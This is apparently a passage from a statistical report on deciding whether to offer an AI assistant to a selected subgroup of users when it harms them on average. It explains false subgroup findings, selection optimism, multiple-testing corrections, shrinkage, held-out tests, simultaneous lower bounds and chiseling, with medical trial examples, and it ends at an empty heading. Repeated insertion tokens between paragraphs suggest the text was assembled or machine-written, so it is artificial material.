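The choice of comparison can make a rule look much better than it is. Imai tested targeting rules on an American experiment that randomly assigned young pupils to small or regular classes. In a sample of 1,911 pupils, Imai used a causal forest to choose who should get a small class, then compared the results with giving out the same number of places at random. Small classes helped on average, so the best single option was a small class for everyone. The last column below compares the results with that option by subtracting the average benefit that the excluded pupils would have missed under random selection.

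| Test | Average effect of a small class | Share the rule selects | Gain over random places | Gain over small classes for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6.78 | 86.6% | 0.31 | −0.60 |
| Maths | 5.78 | 79.1% | 2.29 | +1.08 |
| Writing | 3.65 | 67.4% | 1.43 | +0.24 |

The gain in maths falls by half, and in reading the rule does worse than not targeting. Small classes cost money, so a school might still want to ration them, but the rule adds little to marks.

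Larger gains appear in one of the two flu vaccination experiments analysed in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024). In both, people received randomly chosen text messages encouraging them to get vaccinated. One experiment tested 22 messages on 689,693 Walmart customers, and the other tested 19 messages on 74,811 patients of two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. Shchetkina and Berman used five methods to build rules for matching messages to people. They built the rules on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the other 30%.

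| Experiment | Vaccinated: best single message | Vaccinated: best of the five rules | Relative gain | Range across the five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 31.2% | 32.4% | 4% | 0% to 4% |
| Penn–Geisinger | 31.5% | 37.3% | 18% | 3% to 18% |

A causal forest did best both times. Its figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of five results on the same test data. The standard errors of the vaccination rates are about 0.5 points for Walmart and 1.5 for Penn–Geisinger, so the Walmart gain of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance.

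The smaller experiment did better because its researchers knew more about each person. The Penn–Geisinger data included previous flu vaccinations, smoking, weight and marital status, which the Walmart data lacked. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the traits in both datasets, their measure of how much predicted outcomes varied between people fell from 0.267 to 0.089 in the Penn–Geisinger data, close to Walmart's 0.078. Walmart's experiment had nine times as many participants, but this didn't make up for the missing traits. A provider planning a trial of an assistant may therefore benefit more from measuring more about each user than from recruiting more users, at least once the trial is fairly large.

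Neither experiment closely matches selective deployment. With about 20 messages to choose from, a person's best option can differ from the best one overall in many ways, whereas a provider deciding on access has only two options. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Shchetkina and Berman cite a study in which machine-learning rules did from 31% worse to 15% better than the best single policy, depending on the data they used.

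The closest comparison to an AI assistant is an online tutoring system studied in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025). The system is used in free science courses run by the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. When a student answers a question wrongly, it shows some form of help, such as a hint, a paragraph of explanation or a list of definitions, and the student tries again. Experts wrote several kinds of help for each question, and the system chose among them at random, which created thousands of small trials.

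The researchers first found the best help for each question and gave it to everyone. They tested this live against randomly chosen help. The share of biology students who got their second attempt right was 68.3%, compared with 58.5% with random help, and the share of sessions in which students reached their practice goal was 71.2%, compared with 67.6%.

They then tested whether personalising the help would improve results further. For each of about 7,500 pieces of help, they used a causal forest to choose which students should get that piece instead of the one that was best overall, based on traits such as ability, response time and past results. Personalising significantly improved second attempts for three of these pieces and estimated ability for one, but did not significantly improve the completion of practice sessions for any.

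When Schmucker and colleagues tested one trait at a time, they found that the effect on estimated ability varied with the student's prior ability for 8% of the pieces of help. But the variation was seldom large enough to change which help was best. They caution that most of the questions tested simple recall, and that harder material might produce larger differences between students.

The study could also have missed small benefits. For the one question it reports in detail, about 900 students received each kind of help, so the standard error of the difference between two kinds is about 2 percentage points. A gain of one or two points from personalising would usually have gone undetected, though it would have been small compared with the gain of nearly 10 points from giving every student the same well-chosen help.

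## How a search for subgroups turns up false ones

A search that keeps the groups with the highest estimates can find one that seems to gain even when the assistant harms everybody.

### One trial cut into 20 groups

Suppose an assistant lowers every user's exam mark by 0.1 SD. Researchers test it on 1,000 people, giving half of them access, and then use baseline traits to sort everyone into 20 groups of 50. Each group has 25 people with access and 25 without.

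The standard error of each group's estimate is √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.28 SDs. This is nearly three times the size of the true effect, so the estimates mostly reflect chance. On average, about 7 of the 20 groups will seem to gain.

The best-looking group will seem to gain a lot. If 20 numbers come independently from a bell curve, the largest lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. That figure comes from the integral

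∫ z × 20 φ(z) Φ(z)¹⁹ dz

φ(z) is the height of the curve at z, and Φ(z)¹⁹ is the probability that the other 19 numbers all fall below z. The factor of 20 is needed because any of the 20 numbers could be the largest. The best group's estimate should therefore be about −0.1 + 1.87 × 0.283 = +0.43 SD.

The group may also pass a statistical test. In a one-sided 5% test, an estimate counts as evidence of benefit if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which here means above 0.465 SD. Since the true effect is −0.1, a group passes only if chance raises its estimate by more than 0.565 SD, or 2.0 standard errors. This happens in about 2.3% of groups. The chance that none of the 20 passes is 0.977²⁰, or 63%, so the chance that at least one passes is 37%. The same trial has only a 35% chance of detecting the average harm with an ordinary two-sided test.

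Cutting the 1,000 people into more groups makes matters worse, because there are more chances to be lucky and each estimate is noisier.

| Number of groups | People in each | Expected estimate for the best group (SD) | Chance that at least one group passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | −0.05 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 250 | +0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 100 | +0.21 | 15% |
| 20 | 50 | +0.43 | 37% |
| 40 | 25 | +0.76 | 69% |

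### Selection optimism

Among 20 groups, the one with the highest estimate looks 0.53 SD better than it is. This bias, called selection optimism or the winner's curse, arises because the researchers picked the group after seeing all 20 estimates. If they had named one group in advance, its estimate would have been unbiased.

A better statistical model doesn't remove the optimism in the chosen group's estimate. León and Anderson explain in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) that the optimism comes from taking the maximum over a search, so it arises even when the program that proposes the groups has corrected its own estimates for overfitting. Candidates also multiply quickly. In their search method, two traits, such as age and pretest mark, with four cut-offs each produce 16 one-sided conditions (such as "over 40") and up to 136 groups that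 combine one or two of them.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from the regret of picking the wrong option. In its simulations of experiments with several treatments, the uncorrected estimate was the least biased when the treatments differed greatly, because the winner is then usually the best treatment. When the treatments are nearly alike, the winner's lead is mostly luck. The 20 groups are exactly alike, so it makes no difference which one is chosen, but serving any of them instead of nobody does 0.1 SD of harm per person served.

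A provider that served every group with a positive estimate would be misled in the same way. It would serve about 36% of users and expect to raise the population's average by 0.07 SD, but would lower it by 0.036 SD.

### Flexible models

A person who sorts users into 20 groups knows how many groups there are. A causal tree searches through far more possible groups, which Berk, Olson and colleagues (2018) call automated "data snooping" in *Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects*. A model that fits the noise in one set of people is overfitted, and its predictions fail on new people.

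Large samples do not reliably prevent false subgroups. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), Chen, Aebersold and colleagues tried 17 methods on two stroke trials with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. None of the methods reliably estimated individual effects from training data that carried over to test data, even when both sets came from similar patients. The true effects may have varied little in these trials, but the estimates still varied, and a provider without test data would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

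Analysts can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a review of such analyses, describes two reports that applied causal forests to the same pair of blood-pressure trials. One found that effects varied between patients, and the other did not. In another report, the evidence shifted when the researchers changed only the random seed.

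### Cut-offs chosen after seeing the data

Analysts can overfit without machine learning if they adjust a cut-off until the result looks interesting. An openly described case comes from a late 2025 experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers, run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Developers guessed how long each task would take with and without AI before the task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used these guesses to look for tasks where AI helped more.

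The raw difference between the two guesses gave odd results, so TFD instead split tasks by whether the developer expected AI to save at least 60 minutes. AI sped up tasks that met this threshold by 12% and the others by 5%, compared with 6% overall. TFD reports that the threshold was chosen after some experimentation, in which higher thresholds seemed to give larger differences. The figures were meant to lean towards large speed-ups, to gauge how much the experiment might have missed because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

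The effect should grow with the threshold if developers can tell where AI will help, but noise could produce the same pattern, because fewer tasks pass a higher threshold and their average is less stable. TFD gives no standard errors and doesn't say how many thresholds were tried, so readers can't work out how often chance would produce a gap of 7 points. The result is reasonable to test on new data, but it is weak evidence that the two kinds of task differ. AI also seemed to save time on both kinds, so the estimated effect did not change sign.

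A similar choice in medicine led to a new trial. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes a trial of the drug piracetam in 927 stroke patients. The researchers had planned to compare patients treated within six hours with those treated later, and found no benefit in the early group. When they moved the cut-off to seven hours, the early group seemed to benefit, although that result was not statistically significant. A second trial then tested the drug within seven hours. It stopped early because success looked unlikely, and its results have never been published.

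### Why real differences are hard to see

A short derivation shows why comparing groups takes so much more data than measuring an average effect. Suppose N people take part, half of them with access, and marks have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is a difference between two means, each from N/2 people, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Researchers who compare the effect in two equal halves of the sample, such as younger and older users, need four means, each from N/4 people. The standard error of the difference is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many, as Gelman (2018) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

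A trial needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average harm of 0.1 SD. If half of users lose 0.075 SD and the other half lose 0.125 SD, a trial needs about 50,000 people to have the same chance of detecting that difference. The smaller trial would detect it only 10% of the time. When it did, Gelman calculates, the estimated difference would on average be more than three times the true one, because only a gross overestimate would be statistically significant. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) found in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* that detecting a difference of less than a fifth of the average effect takes at least 100 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

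A difference between two halves of the users is easier to detect when one half truly gains and the other loses, because the difference must then be more than twice the average effect. Gelman's 2023 post on the same subject shows that a difference of exactly twice the average effect takes the same sample to detect as the average effect itself. Suppose one half gains 0.1 SD and the other loses 0.3. About 800 people are then enough to show that the effects differ, but showing a change of sign also requires detecting the better half's gain, which takes about 6,300 people.

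Many researchers test each group separately instead of comparing the groups directly, and claim a difference if only one result is significant. In Brookes and colleagues' simulations of trials with no true difference between groups, this practice led to a false claim of a difference 7% to 66% of the time, depending on the overall effect and the size of the trial. Comparing the groups directly did so 5% of the time, which is the intended error rate.

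### The record in medicine

The best-known warning is a deliberately absurd analysis of ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments. Peto (2011) retells it in *Current misconception 3*. Among about 17,000 patients, 9.4% of those given aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, compared with 11.8% of those not given it. The researchers divided the patients by star sign and combined the signs with the least promising results.

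| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |
| Total | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, but it seemed to halve the death rate among those born under Capricorn. Even if aspirin works equally well for everyone, there is a better than even chance that at least one of 12 groups this size will show no benefit.

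Doctors have acted on a subgroup finding about aspirin that was more plausible than one based on star signs. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a stroke-prevention trial published in 1978 suggested that aspirin did not help women, but only 179 of its 585 patients were women. American regulators approved aspirin for preventing strokes in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

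In *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, Wallach and colleagues (2017) checked 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. A statistically significant difference between groups supported only 46. Of those 46, the trial researchers had planned 13 in advance and corrected one for multiple tests. Researchers had tried to confirm only five in later trials or meta-analyses, and none was confirmed. Five is a small number, and some of the follow-ups may have been too small to detect a real difference. The 41 claims that nobody had properly tested again may be more worrying.

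Researchers seem to test more subgroups when a trial disappoints. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 379 cancer trials in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*. Trials that missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than trials that met it. Researchers corrected the subgroup results for the number of tests in only one of the 379 trials. The trial reports contained 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in different patients, and Sherry and colleagues rated none of them highly credible. A company whose assistant has done badly in a trial would have the same motive to keep searching for subgroups.

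### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% false-positive rate by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the threshold for each is 0.25%, which requires an estimate at least 2.81 standard errors above zero, or 0.79 SD. In the invented trial, this reduces the chance of falsely finding a benefit from 37% to under 2%.

The correction also makes real gains harder to detect. If one of the 20 groups truly gained 0.4 SD, its chance of passing would fall from 41% to 8%. The method is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as León and Anderson's 136 candidates do, because the groups' estimates are correlated. It also works only if the analyst counts every test, including those that found nothing, which is hard after trying cut-offs informally.

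The correction also doesn't make the winning subgroup's estimate more accurate. A harmed group that passed the stricter test would show an estimated gain of at least 0.79 SD, so the few remaining false findings would look more impressive than before.

### Shrinkage towards the average

Shrinkage deals with the estimates themselves, by pulling each one towards the average effect in the whole trial:

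shrunk estimate = average + B × (group's estimate − average), where B = V/(V + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's estimate and V is the variance of the true effects between groups. B is close to zero if the true effects hardly vary or the estimates are very noisy, and the adjusted estimate for every group is then roughly the average. If the true effects vary a lot and the estimates are precise, B is close to one and each group's estimate stays about the same.

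In the invented trial, every group has the same true effect, so V is zero and the best group's estimate shrinks from +0.43 to −0.1. If the true effects had an SD of 0.1 between groups, B would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.08), or 0.11, and the estimate would shrink to −0.04, so we would still expect the group to be harmed. The shrunk estimate rises above zero only if the true effects have an SD of more than about 0.14, which is larger than the average harm of 0.1.

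If the estimate of V, the variance of the true effects, is right and those effects follow a bell curve, shrunk estimates are correct on average even for the best-looking group, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for the number of tests. But V is hard to estimate from 20 noisy groups. A true SD of 0.14 would raise the variance of the 20 estimates from 0.08 to about 0.10, and chance alone moves that variance by about 0.03 either way. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on choosing the best of several treatments, accordingly describes shrinkage as a partial correction. Shrinkage can also hide a large real gain in a small group, because the formula discounts unusual results as probably due to luck.

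Similar penalties exist for models with many traits. In simulations in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*, the penalties improved predictions at almost every sample size, but complex models still overfitted in small samples.

### Whether a harmful average counts against a claimed benefit

Shrinkage implies that the trial's average should affect how we interpret a group's estimate. Suppose again that the true effects have an SD of 0.1 between groups. An estimate of +0.43 shrinks to −0.04 if the trial's average is −0.1, but to +0.14 if the average is +0.1. Peto similarly recommends, without the formula, using the overall result as the guide for every group and giving little weight to each group's own result.

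The stroke drugs that Bath and colleagues discuss mostly showed no overall effect, most likely because they did not work for anyone. An assistant that lowers average marks clearly affects some users, so there is more reason to expect its effects to vary, but it could harm some users more than others without helping any of them.

The average also limits how much a large group can gain. If half of all users gain 0.2 SD and the average effect is −0.1 SD, the other half must lose 0.4 SD on average, and anyone who believes in the gain has to explain that loss as well. The average hardly limits a small group's gain, because if one user in 20 gains 0.4 SD, the rest need to lose only about 0.13 SD on average. Claims about small groups therefore depend almost entirely on noisy estimates from those groups and on what researchers knew beforehand.

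That prior knowledge can matter more than the average. In the invented trial, a group that truly gains 0.4 SD passes the uncorrected test 41% of the time and a harmed group passes 2.3% of the time, so passing multiplies the odds of a real gain rather than harm by about 18. If only one group in 100 truly gains, a group that passes has a 15% chance of being one that does. If there were good reasons before the trial to put that chance at one in five, passing would raise it to 82%. This supports the view of Burke et al. (2015) that subgroup analyses are not inherently unreliable.

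Plausible explanations for subgroup differences are more common than good reasons to expect them. In Peto's example of a good reason, researchers expected clot-dissolving drugs to work better the sooner heart-attack patients received them, and some trials planned that comparison in advance. By contrast, Bath and colleagues describe a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries in which men seemed to benefit more than women. This could be because women's smaller arteries make the surgery riskier. But if women had benefited more, men's more advanced disease would have explained that equally well.

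A subgroup effect can be false even when a well-supported mechanism predicts it. Animal studies, a small pilot trial and a biological rationale suggested that nitroglycerin would help stroke patients who got it early. In a trial of 4,011 people, those treated within six hours did much better with the drug, and the difference between early and late treatment had a p-value of 0.031. But the researchers had tested 15 subgroups, which gives a 54% chance of at least one false positive, and Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to 0.47. A follow-up trial in 1,149 patients found no benefit.

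Researchers have plausible explanations for why AI assistants would help skilled users more, as in Kenya, and for why they would help less skilled users more, as at Alibaba. A provider that would accept either explanation after seeing the data lacks the kind of prior knowledge that could outweigh a harmful average effect. It would need to state before the trial which users will gain and why the others will lose, and to have evidence for this from outside the trial.

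## Statistical guarantees for a group chosen from the data

A provider that finds a promising group by searching a trial's data can sometimes use the same data to confirm that the group gains. If the chosen group does not gain on average, several methods keep the chance of concluding that it does below a rate the provider sets beforehand, usually 5%. Li and Brunskill's test, by contrast, estimates whether personalising helps at all but does not test the final group.

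### Testing the group on held-out data

One method is to split the participants at random into two parts. The provider searches the first part for a group, then uses the second, the held-out data, only to test that group. The search favours groups whose members happened to do well with the assistant, but that luck doesn't carry over to the held-out data, which come from different people assigned at random. The held-out data therefore give an unbiased estimate of the assistant's average effect on the group, however many groups the provider searched and whatever program it used.

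In the earlier example, the assistant lowers everyone's mark by 0.1 SD in a trial of 1,000 people sorted into 20 groups. Testing every group gave a 37% chance of finding at least one false benefit. If the researchers pick the best group using 500 people and test it on the other 500, that chance falls to about 3%. But only 25 of those other 500 belong to the chosen group, so the test would detect a true gain of 0.4 SD in that group only 26% of the time.

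Splitting makes a real gain harder to detect in larger trials too. In the exam case, the short test picks out 38% of users, who gain 1.42 points on average. If the provider had named this group in advance, a trial of 4,000 people would have an 87% chance of detecting the gain with a one-sided 5% test. If the provider uses half of the trial for the search, the chance falls to 62%, even if the search finds exactly the right group. Getting back to 87% would take a trial of 8,000 people. The provider could use fewer people for the search and more for the statistical test, but it would then be more likely to pick the wrong group.

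The guarantee covers only one test. If the first group fails and the provider tries a second on the same held-out data, it is using that data to choose a group, so its risk of a false finding rises above 5%.

The result can also depend on how the data happen to be split. *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (Gao, 2025) compared three methods on a German trial of hormone therapy for breast cancer, using the 439 patients with complete records. Earlier studies had suggested that the therapy worked better in patients with more progesterone receptors, so the task was to find a cut-off and test the therapy's effect in patients above it.

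| Method | Patients chosen | Share of patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the cut-off on a random half, test on the other half | 16 or more receptors | 62.4% | 0.41 |
| Test 19 cut-offs named in advance, with Bonferroni correction | 1 or more | 85.6% | 0.017 |
| Gao's method | 1 or more | 85.6% | 0.0016 |

The p-value of 0.41 comes from a single random split, and another split could have given a different cut-off and a different p-value. Gao warns that this tempts analysts to try several splits and report the one they like. Averaging over many splits makes the result more stable, but each split may select a different group, and these groups are hard to merge into one.

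Gao's own method needs no random split. It orders the patients by receptor count and reveals who received the therapy a few patients at a time, starting from the lowest count. It stops when the estimated effect turns positive. The patients above that point had no influence on where the cut-off fell, so the test can use all of them. However, the test can show only that the therapy affected somebody in the group, not that the group gained on average.

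### A lower bound that holds for every cut-off

Even with held-out data, a provider must still decide how many people to serve. It can rank the held-out people by a score and estimate the effect in the top 10%, the top 11% and so on, but choosing the cut-off with the best estimate is another search through the same data. *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2025) accounts for this search with a lower bound on the effect that holds for all cut-offs at once.

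The score can come from any program, such as a causal forest, provided that the analyst built it on other data. Write Ψ(p) for the true average effect among the share p of users with the highest scores. Ψ(0.2) is then the effect in the top fifth and Ψ(1) is the average effect. The held-out data give an estimate, Ψ̂(p), from which the analyst subtracts a margin, C(p). In large samples, the margin satisfies

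P( Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ̂(p) − C(p) for every p ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted error rate. If the true curve lies above the lower bound everywhere, it also lies above it at whichever p the provider picks. The provider can therefore choose p after seeing the results, and for any reason. It might pick the p with the highest lower bound, or the largest group whose bound exceeds the cost of a licence.

An ordinary lower bound offers this protection only for a single p fixed in advance. In simulations for the 2025 version of the paper, ordinary 95% bounds stayed below the entire true curve only 70% to 87% of the time. The new bounds did so 95% to 96% of the time, even with 100 people. Their margins were about 25% to 50% wider than ordinary ones. Li and Imai also found that widening the ordinary margins by 50% worked about as well.

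The table shows that shortcut applied to the invented score from the exam case, assuming 4,000 held-out people and, for simplicity, estimates equal to the true effects.

| Share served | Estimated effect | Ordinary 95% lower bound | Lower bound for all shares at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.0 | +0.84 | +0.26 |
| 40% | +1.35 | +0.53 | +0.12 |
| 60% | +0.57 | −0.10 | −0.44 |
| 80% | −0.13 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
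| 100% | −0.90 | −1.42 | −1.68 |

The provider could serve the top 40% and claim, with 95% confidence, that this group gains at least 0.12 points on average. With only 2,000 held-out people, every bound in the last column would be negative, so the provider could make no such claim about any group.

The exact margin has two parts:

C(p) = β₀ × s(1)/p + β₁ × s(p)

Here s(p) is the standard error of the estimated effect in the top share p. The first part grows very large as p approaches zero, so a very small group needs a very large estimated gain for its bound to exceed zero. The error in the running total of effects behaves like a random walk as more people join the group. To set β₀ and β₁, the analyst simulates thousands of these walks and picks the narrowest boundary of this form that 95% of them never cross.

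The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the bounds will then rarely rise above zero. It assumes that the participants are a random sample of the population of interest, that access was assigned at random, and that one person's outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's access. The technical conditions are that the effect changes smoothly along the ranking, outcomes have a finite variance, and no two people have the same score, although analysts can break ties at random.

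Li and Imai revised the method in November 2026. The 2025 version relied on a proof that the real error is no more likely to cross the boundary than a standard random walk, so its margins were safe but potentially wider than necessary. They now derive how the error behaves in large samples and simulate it using quantities estimated from the trial. The simulation accounts for two facts: researchers fix the number of people with access beforehand, and the cut-off between ranks is an estimate. In large samples, the error rate should then equal the chosen α, not just stay below it.

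The revision also states that the guarantee is not conditional on finding a group. Suppose 100 companies each test an assistant at α = 5%, and only 10 of the assistants benefit any group. If the method finds a group that benefits for half of those 10, it produces 5 true findings. The other 90 assistants could produce up to 4.5 false ones on average. Nearly half of the groups that companies announce could then be false, even though each company used the method correctly. The share would be smaller if most of those 90 assistants did clear harm, because a harmed group is less likely to pass the test than an unaffected one.

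### The prostate cancer trial

Li and Imai tried their method on a trial of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, in 502 patients with advanced prostate cancer. They compared the 125 patients who received the highest dose with the 127 who received a placebo. Patients on the drug survived 0.3 months less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers had biological reasons to think that oestrogen slows the cancer, and many had already searched these data for patients who benefited.

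Li and Imai trained four models on 13 baseline traits of 103 patients and held out the other 149. For each model, they chose the share of patients that gave the highest lower bound. The figures below come from the 2025 version, except the last column, which shows whether the lower bound was above zero in the 2026 revision. LASSO is a form of regression that drops traits with little predictive value.

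| Model | Share chosen | Estimated gain (months) | 90% lower bound (months) | Above zero in the revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 29.5% | 19.9 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Causal forest | 39.6% | 17.9 | 4.6 | No |
| Causal tree | 54.3% | 7.4 | −3.7 | Yes |
| LASSO | 82.6% | 3.0 | −5.2 | No |

Both versions support a gain in the group that BART chose, but their results differ for the groups that the causal forest and the causal tree chose. A provider that had relied on the causal forest to claim a gain in 2025 would have had to withdraw that claim a year later.

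Even the evidence for BART's group is modest. The group contains about 44 of the held-out patients, and the lower bound on its gain is a sixth of the estimate. In the revision, each model's bound has its own 10% error rate, with no correction for having tried four models, so the chance that at least one of the four bounds is too high could be as much as 40%. Li and Imai also acknowledge that a different split might have produced a different group.

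The average effect provides another check on these estimates. If it was also about −0.3 months among the held-out patients, a gain of 19.9 months in BART's group would mean that everyone else lost almost 9 months on average, while a gain of 3.3 months would mean that they lost less than 2. The smaller gain seems more plausible because it doesn't require the drug to do so much harm to the other 70% of patients.

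### Shrinking the group step by step

Splitting a trial wastes information because data from the people used to search for the group isn't used to test it. Chiseling, a method introduced in 2025, wastes less by letting the analyst keep learning while narrowing the group. The analyst starts with everyone in the group and gradually removes people. The one restriction is that only data from people already removed may guide the next removal.

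The people who remain can still provide a fair test because their outcomes did not influence where the boundary fell, so they are like a fresh random sample of that kind of user. Gao's method uses the same principle, but chiseling works with any number of traits and tests whether the group's average effect is above zero.

In practice, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Reveal the data of a small random part of the trial and use them to train a model that predicts each person's effect. An analyst with good prior knowledge can skip this step.
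2. Remove the person with the lowest predicted effect from the group.
3. Reveal that person's data and update the model.
4. Repeat until the model predicts a gain for everyone still in the group.
5. Test whether the group gains on average, using part of the permitted error rate. If it passes, stop and report the group.
6. If it fails, continue shrinking the group and test again with some of the remaining error rate.

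If the tests use error rates α₁, α₂ and so on, the total risk of reporting a group that doesn't gain is at most

1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

Two tests at about 2.5% each therefore keep the total at 5%.

Suppose the provider in the exam case runs a trial with 4,000 people and has good reason to expect that the strongest students will gain the most. It sorts the participants by pretest mark and removes a fifth of them at a time, to keep the example short.

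| Fifth removed | Estimated effect in that fifth | People left | Estimate needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | −3.9 | 3,200 | | No test |
| Second | −2.3 | 2,400 | | No test |
| Third | −1.1 | 1,600 | +0.98 | Fails |
| Fourth | 0.0 | 800 | +1.35 | Passes |

After the third removal, the provider expects from the trend that the next fifth will roughly break even, so it tests the 1,600 people who are left. Their average is +0.8, which is too low to pass. The provider must learn only that the test failed, not the estimate, because otherwise data from the people still in the group would influence how it shrinks.

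The provider then removes the fourth fifth, finds an estimated effect of zero there, and tests the remaining 800 people. The first test failed, so the average across the top two fifths was below 0.98. Since the fourth fifth averaged zero, the top fifth can't average more than 1.96. Ruling out the luckiest results lowers the threshold for the second test slightly, from 1.38 to 1.35. The top fifth averages +1.6, so it passes.

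If the provider had split the trial in half instead, it would have had only 400 people from the top fifth to test. The threshold would have been 1.64, and the same estimate would have failed the test. The drawback of chiseling is that if the model is wrong early on and removes people who gain, the provider can't put them back.

Chiseling's developers compared it with two other methods in simulated trials with 100 baseline traits. One was ordinary splitting, and the other tests ten nested groups on held-out data, on the same principle as Li and Imai's bounds. Treating everyone brought no benefit on average in these trials, and the share of people who gained ranged from 50% down to 1%. Each method used the division of the data that worked best for it. The value of chiseling's rules was 20% to 59% higher than that of the next-best method's rules, or 13% to 40% higher when the model was of the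 wrong kind for the data.

In simulations where nobody gained or lost, chiseling reported a false group about 5% of the time, as intended. In the simulations with real differences between people, it did so at most 1% of the time. The method's developers produced these results before Li and Imai revised their bounds, and the revised bounds may be more competitive.

The developers also applied chiseling to a question-wording experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The survey asked some people about government spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". The second wording raises support by about 35 percentage points. Using 36,501 responses and 152 features of the respondents, the developers looked for a group in which it raises support by more than 45 points. They found one, about 4% of the sample, in which the observed difference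 was 50 points.

This resembles the problem of an assistant that is harmful on average, because the average effect is 10 points below the threshold of 45, yet one group exceeds it. The guarantee covers only the claim that the group's effect is above 45 points. The estimate of 50 may be too high, because the developers reported the group only after it had passed a test. The search also used far more data than any of the trials of AI assistants described earlier. In the Kenyan trial, 4% of the sample would have been about 26 business owners.

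### Correcting the estimate for the best group

A provider may want to know how much the best group on a fixed list gains, but that group's estimate tends to be too high because the group was chosen for having the highest estimate. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this with a bootstrap, which generates many artificial datasets from the real one to imitate repeating the study. The method adapts a 2020 procedure by Guo and He to data collected without random assignment.

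An ordinary bootstrap would get the correction wrong because chance has already spread the estimates apart, so the leading group would seem further ahead than it is. Guo and colleagues therefore move each group's estimate closer to the leader's before measuring the bias. With n people in the study, they close a fraction 1 − n^(r − 0.5) of each group's gap, where r is a setting between 0 and 0.5 that they choose from the data. With 1,000 people and r = 0.25, a gap of 0.30 SD would shrink to about 0.05 SD.

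For the 20 groups that each lose 0.1 SD, a correction with this setting would lower the best group's estimate from +0.43 to about zero, which removes most of the overestimate. Unlike shrinkage, this method doesn't need an estimate of how much the true effects vary, and unlike splitting, it uses all the data. But the analyst has to list every candidate group beforehand, so it doesn't suit an open-ended search.

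### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees can hold even if some users in the chosen group are harmed. In the table of lower bounds, the top 60% of users gain on average, but those ranked between the top 40% and the top 60% lose on average. With 13,000 held-out people, the lower bound for the top 60% would rise just above zero. A provider serving the largest group with a proven gain would then serve 60% of users instead of 40%, so the larger trial would lead it to a worse rule.

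The provider can avoid this mistake by multiplying each lower bound by the share of users served and choosing the share with the highest product, which here is still the top 40%. The lower bound for that group remains valid because the bounds hold however the provider chooses p. A group defined by score can still include people the system harms.

The guarantees also apply only to the population the participants represent. The business owners in the Kenyan trial answered a Facebook advertisement, and owners who wouldn't have answered it may respond differently to the adviser. A narrow margin doesn't help with this problem, because it reflects only chance in sampling and random assignment.

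The choice of outcome matters just as much. A school that calculated lower bounds from the Turkish pupils' practice marks could have correctly proved that GPT Base raised the practice marks of a large group of them, but this would have been no reason to give them the assistant, because it lowered their exam marks. In the prostate cancer trial, the outcome was the number of months each patient lived during the study, so it did not measure how long patients lived after the study ended or how well anyone felt.

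Some users may gain even if the search finds no group that does. Suppose one user in 20 gains 3 points and everyone else loses. Among 2,000 held-out users, only 100 would be in this group, and the standard error of their average effect is 2 points. Even if the search picked out exactly the right users, an ordinary test would detect their gain only 44% of the time, and a bound that holds for every cut-off would detect it less often.

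A provider would need an upper bound on the effect to argue that no group gains much, and Li and Imai's method can also supply one. But for a group of 100 people, even an ordinary 95% upper bound lies 3.3 points above the estimate, so a provider with an estimate of zero could not rule out a gain of 3 points. The bound would also cover only the groups that the provider can form with this score.

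## Confirming a rule in a new trial, and how much proof to ask for

Guarantees from a single trial protect a provider from being misled by its own search for a rule, but they don't show that the result would recur with new people. A confirmatory trial tests this directly by fixing the rule in advance and recruiting new participants. Doctors have often restricted a drug to the patients who seemed to gain from it, and later trials have supported only some of these restrictions.

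### Two subgroups that did not hold up

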